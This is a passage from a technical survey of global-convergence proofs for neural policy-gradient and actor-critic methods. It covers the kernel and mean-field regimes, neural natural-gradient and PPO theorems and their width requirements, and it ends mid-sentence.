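The kernel K measures how much training on one input changes the network's output at another. If a gradient step raises the output at x by η·K(x,x), it changes the output at x′ by η·K(x,x′). For a very wide version of the network above, K depends only on the angle α between the inputs and equals cos α·(π − α)/(2π). This is 1/2 for identical inputs, 1/6 for inputs 60° apart and 0 for inputs 90° apart, so a third of the change carries over at 60° and none at 90°.

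In the kernel regime, K stays close to its initial value throughout training. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) prove this kind of result for fully connected networks of any depth in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*. They compare the network with its linearised version, which uses the initial gradients as fixed features. If the learning rate is below a threshold, the outputs of the two models stay within order 1/√n of each other during gradient descent, where n is the width of the hidden layers.

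They also measured the effect by training networks with three hidden layers, at different widths n, on 128 images of handwritten digits for about 131,000 steps. The relative change in the weights shrank like 1/√n in the first and last layers and like 1/n in the middle layers. The change in the kernel shrank at a rate closer to 1/n than to the 1/√n of their upper bound.

For ordinary supervised learning, a nearly constant kernel is almost enough to prove global convergence. Take squared-error loss on N training examples, and let λ be the smallest eigenvalue of the N × N matrix of kernel values. The loss then satisfies the PL condition with μ = λ. Because the kernel hardly changes during training, λ stays positive if it starts positive, and the training error shrinks exponentially. In the two-response example, by contrast, μ collapsed as the weight moved away from the optimum.

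Policies are harder to analyze because softmax has plateaus and the data change whenever the policy does. Even if the network is exactly linear in its weights, the policy is only log-linear, and plain policy gradient can get stuck. A proof for neural policies therefore needs more than showing that the network is nearly linear.

The kernel regime is also limited because the random initial weights determine the features and training only learns how to combine them. Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a theorem for lazy training may explain why a wide network converges but not how it learns features. A later section covers proofs in which the features change during training.

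### A neural actor and a neural critic

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Policy Gradient Methods*, used the kernel regime to prove that the natural policy gradient brings a neural policy to the global optimum. To their knowledge, this was the first such guarantee for neural policy-gradient methods. A related proof for PPO, covered in the next section, appeared the same year. The policy update in that version of PPO requires many gradient steps on an inner problem, whereas their natural policy gradient update takes a single step.

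The objective is the expected discounted reward in an MDP, with no KL penalty. Wang and colleagues multiply it by 1 − γ, so if rewards lie between 0 and 1, the resulting objective J does too.

The policy, or actor, uses the two-layer network as its score:

π_θ(a|s) ∝ exp(τ·f((s,a); θ)).

The number τ is an inverse temperature. At τ = 0 the policy is uniform, and as τ grows it concentrates on the actions with the highest network output.

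The critic is a second network, Q_ω(s,a) = f((s,a); ω), with the same width, the same signs and the same random initial weights as the actor. After each policy update, critic training starts again from those initial weights. It uses temporal-difference (TD) learning, which compares the current estimate Q_ω(s,a) with

(1 − γ)·r(s,a) + γ·Q_ω(s′,a′),

where s′ and a′ are the next state and action, and adjusts ω to reduce the difference. The target contains the critic's own estimate, so TD learning is not ordinary gradient descent on a fixed loss. With nonlinear networks it can even diverge. In the kernel regime the critic is nearly linear in ω, and an earlier theorem by Cai and co-authors guarantees that TD learning converges.

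For each policy, Wang and colleagues train the critic for a number of TD steps proportional to m, the number of neurons. If the network class can represent the true values, the critic's root-mean-square error is of order R^(5/4)·m^(−1/8), ignoring a smaller term. Reducing this error tenfold therefore takes 10^8 times as many neurons.

### Why the two networks share a starting point

A natural-gradient step requires solving a linear system with one unknown per policy weight. When the actor and critic share features, the critic's weight vector is already the solution.

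To see this, write φ̄(s,a) for the features of action a minus their average over the policy's actions in state s. The gradient of log π_θ is τ·φ̄, so the Fisher matrix is

F = τ²·E[ φ̄·φ̄ᵀ ].

The policy gradient, with the critic in place of the true values, is τ·E[φ̄·Q_ω]. Suppose that the critic is linear in the same features, so that Q_ω = φ·ω. Since φ̄ averages to zero in each state, one can replace φ by φ̄ inside the expectation, and the gradient becomes τ·E[φ̄·φ̄ᵀ]·ω. Comparing this with F gives

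F·ω = τ·∇J.

The natural gradient F⁻¹·∇J is therefore ω/τ.

Sutton and co-authors introduced this kind of match between actor and critic in 2000 and called it compatibility. In its original form, it requires the gradient of the critic's advantage estimate to equal the gradient of log π. This is easy to arrange for linear functions but generally fails for neural networks, because each network's features depend on its own weights.

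Starting both networks from the same random weights restores it approximately. Both networks stay within R of those weights, so their features stay close to the initial features φ₀. The same architecture with different random weights would not be enough. Each input would then activate different neurons in the two networks, and the weight vector that represents the value function in the critic would represent some other function in the actor.

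The algorithm estimates F and the gradient from a batch of B samples instead of copying ω directly. It then chooses the weight vector δ, within distance R of the initial weights, that comes closest to solving the estimated system. The critic's ω is one of the candidates and nearly solves the system, so the chosen δ must nearly solve it too. This δ therefore represents nearly the same function as ω, at least on the states and actions that the current policy visits.

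### One natural-gradient step

With δ_i as the solution at step i, the update is

τ_{i+1} = τ_i + η,

τ_{i+1}·θ_{i+1} = τ_i·θ_i + η·δ_i.

Because the network is nearly linear in its weights, the same relation holds for the scores:

τ_{i+1}·f(·; θ_{i+1}) ≈ τ_i·f(·; θ_i) + η·Q_ω.

The step therefore adds η times the estimated value to each action's score, which multiplies π(a|s) by exp(η·Q_ω(s,a)) before normalisation. This is the tabular natural-gradient step with the critic's estimates in place of the true values.

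The update also keeps the weights close to their starting point. Dividing the second equation by τ_{i+1} shows that θ_{i+1} is a weighted average of θ_i and δ_i. Both lie within R of the initial weights, so their average does too. Training starts at τ = 0, and after T steps θ is the average of δ_1, …, δ_T.

Wang and colleagues set η = 1/√T, so τ grows to about √T by the end of training, which is about 230 for a run of 53,000 steps. If the network's outputs for two actions differ by only 0.1, their scores then differ by 23, and one action is about 10 billion times as likely as the other. The policy can therefore become nearly deterministic while the weights barely move.

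Language-model fine-tuning has no such multiplier. The softmax temperature normally stays fixed during training, so a model can become more decisive only if its weights change enough to spread the scores apart. The weights move little in this theorem partly because of how Wang and colleagues parameterise the policy, so the result isn't evidence that a real model's weights stay close to their initial values.

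### Adding up the steps

The proof follows the tabular argument, but instead of log(1/π(y*)) it tracks the KL divergence from the best policy π* to the current policy π_i, averaged over the states that π* visits. Call this average D_i. If a step multiplies the action probabilities by exp(η·Q) and rescales them, a short calculation gives

D_i − D_{i+1} ≥ η·E_{s∼d*}[ Σ_a Q(s,a)·(π*(a|s) − π_i(a|s)) ] − C·η²,

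where d* is the distribution of states under π* and C is a constant that bounds how much one step can change the scores.

By the performance difference lemma, the expectation on the right equals (1 − γ)·(J(π*) − J(π_i)). So

η·(1 − γ)·(J(π*) − J(π_i)) ≤ D_i − D_{i+1} + C·η².

In the sum over T steps, the intermediate divergences cancel and leave at most D_1, which is no more than log|A| because the initial policy is uniform. Dividing by η·T and setting η = 1/√T gives

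average shortfall ≤ (log|A| + C) / ((1 − γ)·√T).

For example, suppose there are 10 actions, γ = 0.9 and T = 53,000, and ignore C and all estimation errors. D starts at 2.3 or less, and each step lowers it by at least 0.000043 as long as the shortfall exceeds 0.1. Because D cannot go below zero, the shortfall can exceed 0.1 for at most about 53,000 steps.

The full theorem adds error terms for the finite batch, the critic and the network's departure from linearity. Wang and colleagues show that these terms are small enough if the width is of order R^10·T^6 and the batch size is of order R²·T². At the best iterate, the expected shortfall is then of order

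log|A| / ((1 − γ)·√T).

The proof bounds the average over all iterates, so the same bound holds for a policy picked at random from the training run, but not necessarily for the final policy.

The telescoping argument does not require a uniform initial policy. If training began at a reference policy, D_1 would be the divergence from π* to that policy, which could be much smaller than log|A|. But the rest of the proof needs random initial weights, which a pretrained model doesn't have.

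### How wide the network has to be

With R and all unspecified constants set to 1, 10 actions, and γ = 0.9, the bound guarantees a shortfall of 0.1 when √T = 2.3/(0.1 × 0.1) = 230, so T is about 53,000. The width T^6 is then about 2 × 10^28, and the batch size T² is about 3 billion. After each policy update, the critic needs a number of TD steps proportional to the width, or about 10^33 steps in total. The network has about 10^16 times as many neurons as a trillion-weight model has weights.

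The power of T comes mostly from the growing inverse temperature, τ. Under the proof's assumptions, the network differs from a linear function by an amount of order R^(3/2)·m^(−1/4). The policy multiplies the network's output by τ, which magnifies this error by up to √T. Each update changes the scores by only about 1/√T times the estimated values, so the error relative to the update grows by another factor of √T. The error in the final bound is therefore of order T·R^(3/2)·m^(−1/4). This must be at most 1/√T, which requires m to be of order R^6·T^6. The critic's error requires a width of order R^10·T^4, and a width of R^10·T^6 satisfies both requirements.

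The requirement is therefore sensitive to the inputs. Halving the target shortfall takes four times as many updates and 4,096 times the width, and doubling R multiplies the width by 1,024. The simplified bound also omits the term 9R², which appears alongside log|A| in the full theorem. With R = 1, restoring this term raises T to about 1.3 million and the width to about 4 × 10^36.

The theorem gives a sufficient condition with unspecified constants, so these numbers are not predictions, and a far narrower network may converge just as well. Several steps of the proof are also loose. In the example with a million neurons, where the movement was spread evenly, the linearisation error was of order R²/√m. The general bound also has to cover uneven movement and is much weaker, at R^(3/2)·m^(−1/4). Lee and colleagues found good agreement between real and linearised networks at practical widths, although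 they studied supervised learning, not policies. Still, the calculation shows that this theorem gives no guarantee for any network that anyone could build.

### The plain gradient and the density ratio

Wang and colleagues prove only that the plain policy gradient converges to a stationary point, where no small move inside the ball of radius R improves the objective. They fix τ at 1, assume that the gradient changes smoothly with the weights, and project the weights back into the ball after each step. With a width of order T^8·R^18 and a batch of order √T, the squared size of the gradient, adjusted for the projection, falls like 1/√T at the best iterate.

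Whether that point is any good depends on a ratio of probabilities. Let σ* and σ be the distributions of state–action pairs under the best and the current policy, and let d* and d be the corresponding distributions of states. Define

g(s,a) = σ*(s,a)/σ(s,a) − d*(s)/d(s).

The performance difference lemma, rewritten as an average over the current policy's own data, becomes

(1 − γ)·(J(π*) − J(π)) = E_{(s,a)∼σ}[ g(s,a)·A^π(s,a) ].

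At a stationary point θ̂, the average of φ(s,a)·(θ − θ̂)·A^π(s,a) is at most zero for every θ in the ball. If one of the functions φ·(θ − θ̂) equaled g, the right-hand side above would also be at most zero and the policy would be optimal. If the closest such function differs from g by a root-mean-square error e, the shortfall is at most 2·Q_max·e/(1 − γ), where Q_max bounds the rewards, so a stationary point is nearly optimal if the network's features can nearly represent g.

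When a whole response counts as one action, every policy faces the same prompts, so g reduces to π*(y|x)/π(y|x) − 1. Suppose the best policy always gives a response to which the current policy assigns probability 10^−15. Then g is about 10^15 at that response and −1 at every other. A network whose outputs can change by at most R cannot represent this g, which is how the plateau from the tabular case still appears here. The error e is about 3 × 10^7, which makes the bound useless.

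With τ = 1, the condition on g also conflicts with a fixed R. No policy in the ball can change any score by more than R. If R = 1 and ten actions start equally likely, no action's probability can rise above about 0.45. If some actions are strictly worse than others, every policy in the ball falls short of the optimum by at least a fixed amount at every width. But if the features could represent g, the theorem would imply that this shortfall goes to zero as the width grows. The condition can therefore hold in very wide networks only if R grows with the width.

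Wang and colleagues also analyse a version without the projection, in which the weights can move a distance of order √T. The required width then rises to R^10·T^12.

If the condition on g holds at every iterate, the shortfall at the best iterate falls at the rate T^(−1/4). In the earlier example, with all constants again set to 1, a shortfall of 0.1 would require 10^8 updates and a width of 10^64.

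| | Natural policy gradient | Plain policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed limit | The best policy | A stationary point |
| Shortfall after T updates | log\|A\|/((1 − γ)√T) | T^(−1/4), if the features can represent g |
| Width | R^10·T^6 | R^18·T^8 |
| Batch size | R²·T² | √T |
| Inverse temperature | Grows to about √T | Fixed at 1 |

### What the theorems assume

Both theorems assume that the value function of every possible policy, including bad ones, lies in a class of functions tied to the kernel. These are the functions that an infinitely wide network can represent when its features keep their initial random values and its weights move by a limited amount, which R controls. This assumption is a form of realizability.

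The assumption requires a much wider network when values change sharply between similar inputs. Changing one digit can turn a correct answer to a maths problem into a wrong one. If the input encoding places the two answers close together, the value function needs a large R to separate them, and the required width grows with the tenth power of R.

A more technical assumption limits how often inputs fall near the boundaries where neurons switch. For any plane through the origin, the probability that a state–action pair falls within a distance u of it must be at most a constant times u. A distribution over finitely many inputs can't satisfy this, because at least one input has positive probability and some plane passes exactly through it. Text therefore violates the condition. The violation may matter only for the proof, since random initial weights also make it unlikely that a given input starts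 near a switching boundary, as in the example with a million neurons.

The proofs also assume independent samples, drawn for the actor from the states its policy visits and for the critic from the policy's long-run distribution. In robotics and games, consecutive states are strongly correlated, so the algorithm has to run for a while between draws. For language models, the actor's assumption is easy to satisfy because each response starts afresh from a prompt. The next section covers proofs with more realistic sampling.

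The exploration problem enters through bounded concentrability, which the theorem for the natural gradient requires. For each policy π_i that training produces, with state–action distribution σ_i, the quantity

( E_{σ_i}[ (σ*/σ_i)² ] )^(1/2)

must stay below a constant c₀, as must three similar quantities. In words, the best policy must never favour states and actions that the current policy almost never tries. Wang and colleagues treat c₀ as a fixed number, so it does not appear in the final rate.

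For a single prompt with one best response y*, this quantity is 1/√π_i(y*). It is about 3.2 at the start of training with 10 actions. For a uniform policy over the 10^470 possible responses of 100 tokens, it is 10^235, although log|A| is only about 1,080. A pretrained model that gives the best response a probability of 10^−15 lowers it to about 3 × 10^7. But c₀ multiplies the sampling error, which shrinks only with the fourth root of the batch size, so the required batch grows with c₀^4, which is about 10^30 for the pretrained model.

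The bound on c₀ also has to hold throughout training, as τ grows and the policy becomes more deterministic. If sampling makes the policy concentrate on the second-best response, as it usually did in the three-response example, the probability of the best response falls towards zero and no finite c₀ is large enough. The theorem excludes such runs by assumption and doesn't prove that the algorithm avoids them.

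## Later kernel-regime proofs: PPO, deeper networks and realistic sampling

The theorem for the natural policy gradient covers one algorithm, networks with a single hidden layer, and independent samples. Later proofs in the kernel regime extend it to PPO, to deeper networks and to samples from one continuous run. To get these extensions, several of the proofs use an actor that is not a neural network.

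### PPO as a step in function space

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Proximal/Trust Region Policy Optimization Attains Globally Optimal Policy*, prove that a version of PPO with a neural actor and a neural critic converges to the best policy. Each iteration looks for the policy π that maximises

E_s[ Σ_a π(a|s)·Q(s,a) − (1/η)·KL(π(·|s) ‖ π_k(·|s)) ],

where π_k is the current policy, Q is the critic's estimate, and the average runs over the states that π_k visits. This is the KL-regularised objective from fine-tuning with π_k in place of the reference policy and 1/η in place of β. The solution has the same form too:

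π_{k+1}(a|s) ∝ π_k(a|s)·exp(η·Q(s,a)).

The penalty is on divergence from the latest policy rather than a fixed one, so it limits each step but not the total distance travelled, and the overall objective is expected reward alone. The proof also covers a version of trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which caps the divergence instead of penalising it, because the two updates are the same for a suitable η.

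Optimisation theorists know this kind of update as mirror descent, which is gradient ascent with step length measured by a divergence such as KL. Mirror descent normally needs a concave objective. Liu and colleagues get by with a weaker property, which they call one-point monotonicity:

E_{s∼d*}[ Σ_a Q^π(s,a)·(π*(a|s) − π(a|s)) ] ≥ 0 for every policy π.

In words, under any policy's Q-function, the best policy's actions score at least as high as that policy's own, on average over the states the best policy visits. This follows from the performance difference lemma. The rest of the argument is a sum of KL divergences from π*, as in the proof for the natural gradient.

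If the critic and the actor were exact, the best of K iterates would fall short by at most

2·√(M·log|A|) / ((1 − γ)·√K),

where M is at least 2R² and R again limits how far the weights can move. With 10 actions, γ = 0.9 and R = 1, this bound guarantees a shortfall of 0.1 only after at least 184,000 iterations.

### Fitting a network to the step

A network cannot take the ideal step exactly, so the algorithm fits one to it by least squares. The policy is again proportional to exp(τ_k·f_k), where f_k is the network's output and the inverse temperature τ_k equals k·η. Taking logarithms of the ideal update gives the target for the new network:

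f_{k+1} = (k·f_k + Q_k)/(k + 1).

The target is the running average of the critic's estimates. At each iteration, stochastic gradient descent fits the network to this target, starting from the same random weights.

An error in this fit affects the policy more than an error in the critic, because the policy multiplies the fitted output by (k + 1)·η, while the latest critic estimate enters the scores with a weight of only η. By the last iteration, the fitting error counts K times as much. Liu and colleagues state that the actor needs a width of order K^6·R^10 and the critic K²·R^10, with about K³·R^4 gradient steps per iteration. These figures omit factors for coverage and the number of actions.

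The stated requirements appear to be too small. Liu and colleagues bound the mean-squared error of each fit, but a fitting error affects the policy in proportion to its size, not to its square. The final bound should therefore contain the square root of the mean-squared error, which the lemma as printed omits.

With the square root, the same argument requires an actor width of order K^12·R^10 and K^6·R^4 gradient steps. The critic's width must be of order K^4·R^10, as in the natural-gradient proof. The 1/√K rate still holds, and a wide enough network still reaches the best policy. But for 184,000 iterations and R = 1, the required actor width rises from about 10^31 to about 10^63.

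### How the analysed algorithm differs from PPO in use

Most implementations of PPO clip probability ratios and do not rely on this KL penalty. For an action with a positive advantage, the clipped objective stops increasing once the new probability exceeds the old one by a set fraction, often 20%. Suppose a response has probability 0.01. With η = 1, the KL-penalised step multiplies that probability by e² ≈ 7.4 if the advantage is 2 and by e⁴ ≈ 55 if it is 4, before normalisation. In both cases, the clipped objective stops increasing once the probability reaches 0.012.

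The proof depends on the exponential form of the update, so it does not apply to PPO with clipping or to GRPO, which usually keeps the clipping and replaces the critic with the average score of several responses to the same prompt. The KL-penalised version of the original PPO also lacks this closed form, because it measures the divergence in the opposite direction, KL(π_k ‖ π).

The regression step is also unlike language-model training. It discards the actor's current weights at each iteration, which for a language model would mean discarding the pretraining. It draws states from the current policy but actions uniformly at random, so that the fit is equally good for all actions.

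Sampling actions uniformly solves part of the coverage problem. With a single state, it keeps the actor's coverage term below √(2|A|), even if the policy has become nearly deterministic. This bound is about 316 for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. But if a whole response is one action, the actor would train on random strings of tokens, and the term could reach about 10^235. The critic still learns from the policy's own samples, so its coverage problem remains.

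### A sign error in a related proof

Xu, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Appendix to STOPS*, report a sign error in an extension of the PPO convergence proof above. The extension is by Zhong, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *Risk-Sensitive Deep RL*.

Zhong and colleagues maximise the long-run average reward ρ(π) while keeping its variance below a threshold. With a multiplier λ for the constraint, the policy should maximise ρ(π) minus λ times the variance. The variance contains ρ(π)², which standard reinforcement learning cannot handle, so they introduce an auxiliary number y and use the identity

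ρ² = max_y (2yρ − y²).

For a fixed y, the problem becomes ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward r − λr² + 2λy·r. The algorithm alternates between taking a PPO-style step on this reward and resetting y to the current average reward.

Write y* for the best policy's average reward. The policy step uses the current y instead of y*, which adds a term to the bound on each step:

2λ·(y* − y)·(ρ(π*) − ρ(π)).

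Since y is close to ρ(π) and y* equals ρ(π*), this term is about 2λ·(ρ(π*) − ρ(π))², which is positive. In the proof of Lemma 4.15, Zhong and colleagues write y − y* instead, which makes the term look negative, so they drop it.

The objection is therefore correct. The proof also drops a negative term elsewhere, but restoring it would cancel only half of the missing term.

The lemma's proof is wrong, and a small example shows that the lemma is also false. The example has one state, three actions with rewards 1, 0 and 0, a uniform starting policy, and λ = 6. The average reward is 1/3, so the transformed reward is 1 − 6 + 4 = −1 for the best action and 0 for the others, and the first step makes the best action less likely. For small η, the lemma implies that the KL divergence from π* falls by at least about 2η, but it rises by about 2η/3. The example does not show that the final theorem is false,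 because λ also changes during training.

Xu and colleagues leave the proof unrepaired and add an assumption that the policy's expected reward approaches that of π* at the rate 1/√k. In support, they cite the theorems for neural PPO and the neural natural gradient, but those theorems concern algorithms that maximise expected reward alone, whereas their own method keeps λ constant and uses the transformed reward. The assumption excludes failures like the example with λ = 6, where the best action's probability would keep falling until the policy received no reward, although always choosing that action gives a reward of 1 with no variance.

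The theorem for PPO does not involve y, so this error does not affect it.

### Deeper networks

Zhong and colleagues use H-layer networks for both the actor and the critic. The sign error does not affect their bounds on how well such networks fit a target. The bound for the actor comes from a 2020 paper by Fu and co-authors on single-timescale actor–critic training, in which the actor and the critic update together.

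For a network of width m, the mean-squared error includes a term of order

R^(8/3)·H^7·m^(−1/6)·log m.

To keep this term fixed when H doubles, the width must grow by a factor of about 2^42, or four trillion, even ignoring the logarithm. Zhong and colleagues' width requirement accordingly contains K^9·R^16·H^42. Their error-propagation lemma is missing the same square root as the PPO lemma, so the true power of K is probably higher. These bounds show how quickly the available arguments weaken as layers are added, and they don't measure how badly deep networks train.

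Recent papers on deeper networks mostly analyse the network only in the critic. Naskar and Aggarwal (2026), in *Hierarchical Multilevel Monte Carlo for Order-Optimal Neural Actor-Critic in Average-Reward CMDPs*, use a critic with any number of layers, but their actor is a "general" parameterised policy, which could be a neural network, a log-linear policy or something else. Their bound holds up to an approximation error for the policy class, and the theorem does not show that this error is small for a neural network.

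This makes the result weaker than it may sound. A proof with a neural actor, such as the one for PPO, has to show that gradient steps on the network's weights produce nearly the right change in the policy. With an abstract actor, any failure to do so is counted in the approximation error, which more samples do not reduce.

The critic also stays in the kernel regime, and each of its updates uses the network's gradient at the starting weights. The setting suits text better because it has finitely many states and actions and smooth activation functions such as GELU. The proof therefore does not rely on the earlier condition about inputs near a switching boundary, which text violates.

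### Samples from one continuous run

The mixing time is the number of steps after which the distribution of an agent's states is close to the long-run distribution, wherever the agent started. It measures how long successive states stay correlated.

A simple remedy is thinning, which keeps only occasional samples and discards the rest. Naskar and Aggarwal note that Gaur and co-authors used it in 2024. Thinning requires knowing the mixing time, which is unknown in practice.

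Satheesh, Barman and colleagues (2026), in *Global Convergence of Average Reward Constrained MDPs with Neural Critic*, avoid this requirement. They study constrained problems, where the policy must maximise one long-run average while keeping another within a limit. Their algorithm combines natural-gradient steps on the policy with a multiplier that rises when the policy violates the constraint. With a multi-layer critic and a general policy, the shortfall and the constraint violation both fall at a rate of T^(−1/4), up to approximation errors and logarithmic factors. Naskar and Aggarwal improve the rate to T^(−1/2), where the expected number of samples is of order T.

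The improvement comes from treating bias and noise differently. Random errors in the critic partly cancel over many policy updates, but a systematic error pushes every update the same way. The analysis therefore allows a noisy critic, as long as its squared bias is of order 1/T. Ordinary training would need about T critic steps per policy update to make the bias that small, which would use up the sample budget almost immediately.

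Naskar and Aggarwal get around this with multilevel Monte Carlo, a method that occasionally does a long calculation and gives it a large weight. Let v_n be an estimate that averages over n consecutive steps. The algorithm draws a random whole number U that equals j with probability 2^(−j), and computes

v_1 + 2^U·(v_{2^U} − v_{2^(U−1)}).

If 2^U exceeds a cap, the estimator uses v_1 alone. The factor 2^U cancels the probability of drawing U, so the expected value is v_1 + (v_2 − v_1) + (v_4 − v_2) + …, which simplifies to the longest average allowed. With a cap of 1,024 steps, the estimate has the bias of a 1,024-step average but uses only about 10 steps on average, though it is noisier.

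They apply this method twice, to the length of each run and to the number of critic training steps. The second application is new in their paper. It produces a critic with the same bias as one trained for about T steps, but the expected number of steps grows only as a power of log T.

This rate is much stronger than the one for PPO when the two are compared by sample count. Liu and colleagues' bound requires K iterations with about K³ samples each for a shortfall of order 1/√K, so the shortfall shrinks as the total number of samples to the power −1/8. With the corrected square root, the power is −1/14. However, their bound includes the errors of the neural actor, which the T^(−1/2) rate excludes.

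Correlation between samples is a smaller problem for language models than for robots, and the assumption behind these proofs fits text poorly. Naskar and Aggarwal require that the agent can eventually reach every state from every other state under every policy. But a policy that always picks the same token never reaches partial responses that contain other tokens.

Good coverage remains an assumption in other recent work on neural critics. *Finite-Time Convergence and Regret Guarantees for Neural Reinforcement Learning in POMDPs* (2026) covers problems in which the agent cannot observe the full state. It separately bounds the error from treating the critic as linear and the error from the network's limited expressiveness. But the final result depends on a concentrability coefficient, which compares the data the best policy would generate with the data the current policy generates.

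### Policies built directly from kernels

In the kernel regime, a wide network behaves like a function built from its kernel, so one can also optimise that function directly, without the network. *Sampling Complexity of TD and PPO in RKHS* (Zou, Ren and colleagues, 2026) does this in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), which consists of weighted sums of kernel functions K(·, x_i) and their limits. The neural tangent kernel is one possible choice of K.

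Their critic is such a weighted sum, trained with a version of TD learning. The algorithm doesn't train the actor separately. After each evaluation, it adds a multiple of the critic's function to a running total F and sets the new policy proportional to exp(F). This is the same exponential update as in neural PPO, but without the regression step that caused the enormous width requirement.

The policy takes more computation to use as training goes on. After 1,000 iterations with 1,000 samples each, computing F for a single action takes about a million kernel evaluations. Zou and colleagues test the approach on control tasks such as CartPole and HalfCheetah, and report that sample schedules based on the theory improve stability. These tasks are far smaller than text generation.

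The convergence bound depends on the critic's errors, the step sizes, and the average KL divergence from the optimal policy to the starting policy. If the critic is accurate enough, the best iterate's gap to the optimal return shrinks like 1/√K over K iterations. As in the natural-gradient proof, a pretrained starting policy can make the KL term much smaller than a uniform one would. Because this method has no random starting weights, a pretrained model could be a good starting point if the kernel can represent its log-probabilities.

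The critic is the difficult part because the bound uses its largest error over all states and actions. This removes the need for a concentrability coefficient, but the critic must then be accurate even for responses unlike anything in the data. The explicit rates are for the critic's average error, not its largest. For the neural tangent kernel of a two-layer network with d-dimensional inputs, the average error falls like n^(−(d+1)/(4d)) in the number of samples n. With d = 100, reducing it tenfold takes about 9,000 times as many samples.

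These rates also assume that the sampling density stays between two positive constants. As a policy learns to avoid bad actions, the lower constant has to shrink towards zero. The samples must be independent too, although the algorithm may choose the distribution of starting states.

The table compares the results. K is the number of policy updates, and T is the order of the total number of samples. The widths are the ones the papers state, without the correction for the square root.

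| Work | Actor | Critic | Sampling | Width | Rate | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Two-layer network | Two-layer network | Independent | K^6·R^10 | K^(−1/2) | Global, best iterate |
| Zhong and colleagues | Multi-layer network | Multi-layer network | Independent | K^9·R^16·H^42 | K^(−1/2) | Global claim, but the proof has an error |
| Satheesh and colleagues | General policy | Multi-layer network | One continuous run | Part of the approximation error | T^(−1/4) | Global, up to approximation errors |
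| Naskar and Aggarwal | General policy | Multi-layer network | One continuous run | Part of the approximation error | T^(−1/2) | Global on average over iterates, up to approximation errors |
| Zou and colleagues | Exponential of kernel functions | Kernel function | Independent, from chosen starting states | No network | K^(−1/2) | Global, best iterate, if the critic is accurate everywhere |

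## Proofs in the mean-field regime, where the network's features move

Every proof in the kernel regime relies on the neurons barely moving. The mean-field regime removes this restriction by changing one factor in the network's definition. Neurons then move a distance that does not shrink to zero as the network gets wider, so training can change the features. But the network is no longer nearly linear in its weights, which makes convergence much harder to prove.

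### From 1/√m to 1/m

Let ψ(s,a;w) be what a neuron with weights w contributes to the score of action a in state s. A mean-field network averages the contributions of its m neurons,

f(s,a) = (1/m)·Σ_i ψ(s,a;w_i),

whereas a network in the kernel regime divides the sum by √m. The policy is proportional to exp(f(s,a)).

Suppose training has to raise a score by 1, and all m = 1,000,000 neurons change the score in the same direction. With the factor 1/√m, each neuron's contribution before scaling has to change by only 0.001. With 1/m, it has to change by 1, and adding neurons doesn't reduce this change. ReLU neurons that move this far switch on or off for many inputs, so the gradient features and the neural tangent kernel change. Each neuron's gradient also contains the factor 1/m, so theorists multiply the learning rate by m to keep the neurons' speed independent of the width.

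An average doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so only the distribution of the neurons matters. For a very wide network, one can replace the list of neurons with a probability distribution ν over weights and write f(s,a) = ∫ψ(s,a;w) ν(dw). Training then moves this distribution. With an entropy bonus of strength β, the equations of motion are, up to a constant factor,

F(w; ν) = E_{s∼d}[ Cov_{a∼π}( ∇_w ψ(s,a;w), Q(s,a) − β·log π(a|s) ) ],

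∂ν/∂t = −div(ν·F).

The first equation gives the velocity of a neuron with weights w. The neuron moves in the direction that raises the scores of actions whose entropy-adjusted value is above the state's average. Neurons influence each other only through the policy they jointly produce. In the second equation, the density of neurons at any point changes only because neurons flow in or out.

In supervised learning, this change of viewpoint often makes the problem convex, because the loss is convex in the network's output and the output is linear in ν. It doesn't make policy optimisation convex. In the two-response example, the plateau makes the objective non-concave even in the single score θ.

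### If training converges, the limit is optimal

*Global optimality of softmax policy gradient with single hidden layer neural networks* (Agazzi and Lu, 2020) studies the plain policy gradient in continuous time, with exact gradients and an entropy bonus. Each neuron has the form ψ = w₀·φ(s,a;w̄), where w₀ is its output weight and φ is a hidden unit with weights w̄. Agazzi and Lu prove that if the distribution of neurons converges, the limiting policy is globally optimal.

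Apart from smoothness, the theorem has two main conditions. First, combinations of hidden units must be able to approximate any function of states and actions. Second, the initial distribution of weights must be spread widely enough that every continuous path from large negative to large positive output weights crosses it. Setting all output weights to zero and drawing the hidden weights from a Gaussian satisfies the second condition.

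The first half of the proof concerns fixed points. Suppose the distribution has stopped moving and covers all of weight space. The velocity in the direction of w₀ is then zero at every w̄, which means

E[ φ(s,a;w̄)·δ(s,a) ] = 0, where δ(s,a) = Q(s,a) − β·log π(a|s) − V(s).

So δ is uncorrelated with every hidden unit. Combinations of these units can approximate any function, including δ itself, so δ must be zero. The policy is then proportional to exp(Q/β) in every state, which is the condition for the regularised optimum. A log-linear policy has a fixed, finite set of features, and δ can be uncorrelated with all of them without being zero.

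The second half shows that training cannot converge to a suboptimal fixed point. A continuous flow can stretch the initial distribution but can't open a gap in it in finite time. The distribution could still collapse in the limit, which Agazzi and Lu rule out by contradiction. If the distribution converged to a suboptimal fixed point, the velocity field would hardly change near that point, and some hidden units would still be correlated with δ. The output weights of neurons with such units would then grow steadily without bound, so the distribution would not converge.

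The theorem assumes that training converges, which is a substantial assumption. The network can approximate the optimal scores arbitrarily well, but reproducing them exactly may require weights that grow without bound. If no distribution of neurons reproduces them exactly, the theorem implies that training never converges.

Even when training converges, the theorem gives no bound on how long it takes. In the two-response example with β = 0.5, plain gradient ascent always reaches the optimum, but getting to θ = 0 takes about 4,000 units of time from θ = −10 and about 46 million from θ = −20.

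Agazzi and Lu prove that, at any fixed time, the neurons of a finite network follow the limiting equation ever more closely as the width grows. They don't bound the width required, which could increase with the length of training. They also trained networks of 800 neurons on two small problems, one with a single state and one with a 100 × 100 grid of states and actions. The shortfall fell steadily in every run they report, but at different speeds. A five-neuron network generated the optimal scores, so the larger networks could represent them easily.

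### A rate in exchange for strong regularisation

Kerimkulov, Leahy and colleagues (2022), in *Convergence of Policy Gradient for Entropy Regularized MDPs with Neural Network Approximation*, prove exponential convergence by adding a second penalty, this time on the neurons. Their objective is

V(π_ν) − (σ²/2)·KL(ν ‖ ν₀),

where ν₀ is a fixed distribution, such as a standard Gaussian. V may also include an entropy bonus for the policy, but the theorem doesn't need one. In the training algorithm, the new penalty amounts to weight decay plus random noise.

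The theorem requires

c = (σ²/2)·κ − C − L > 0.

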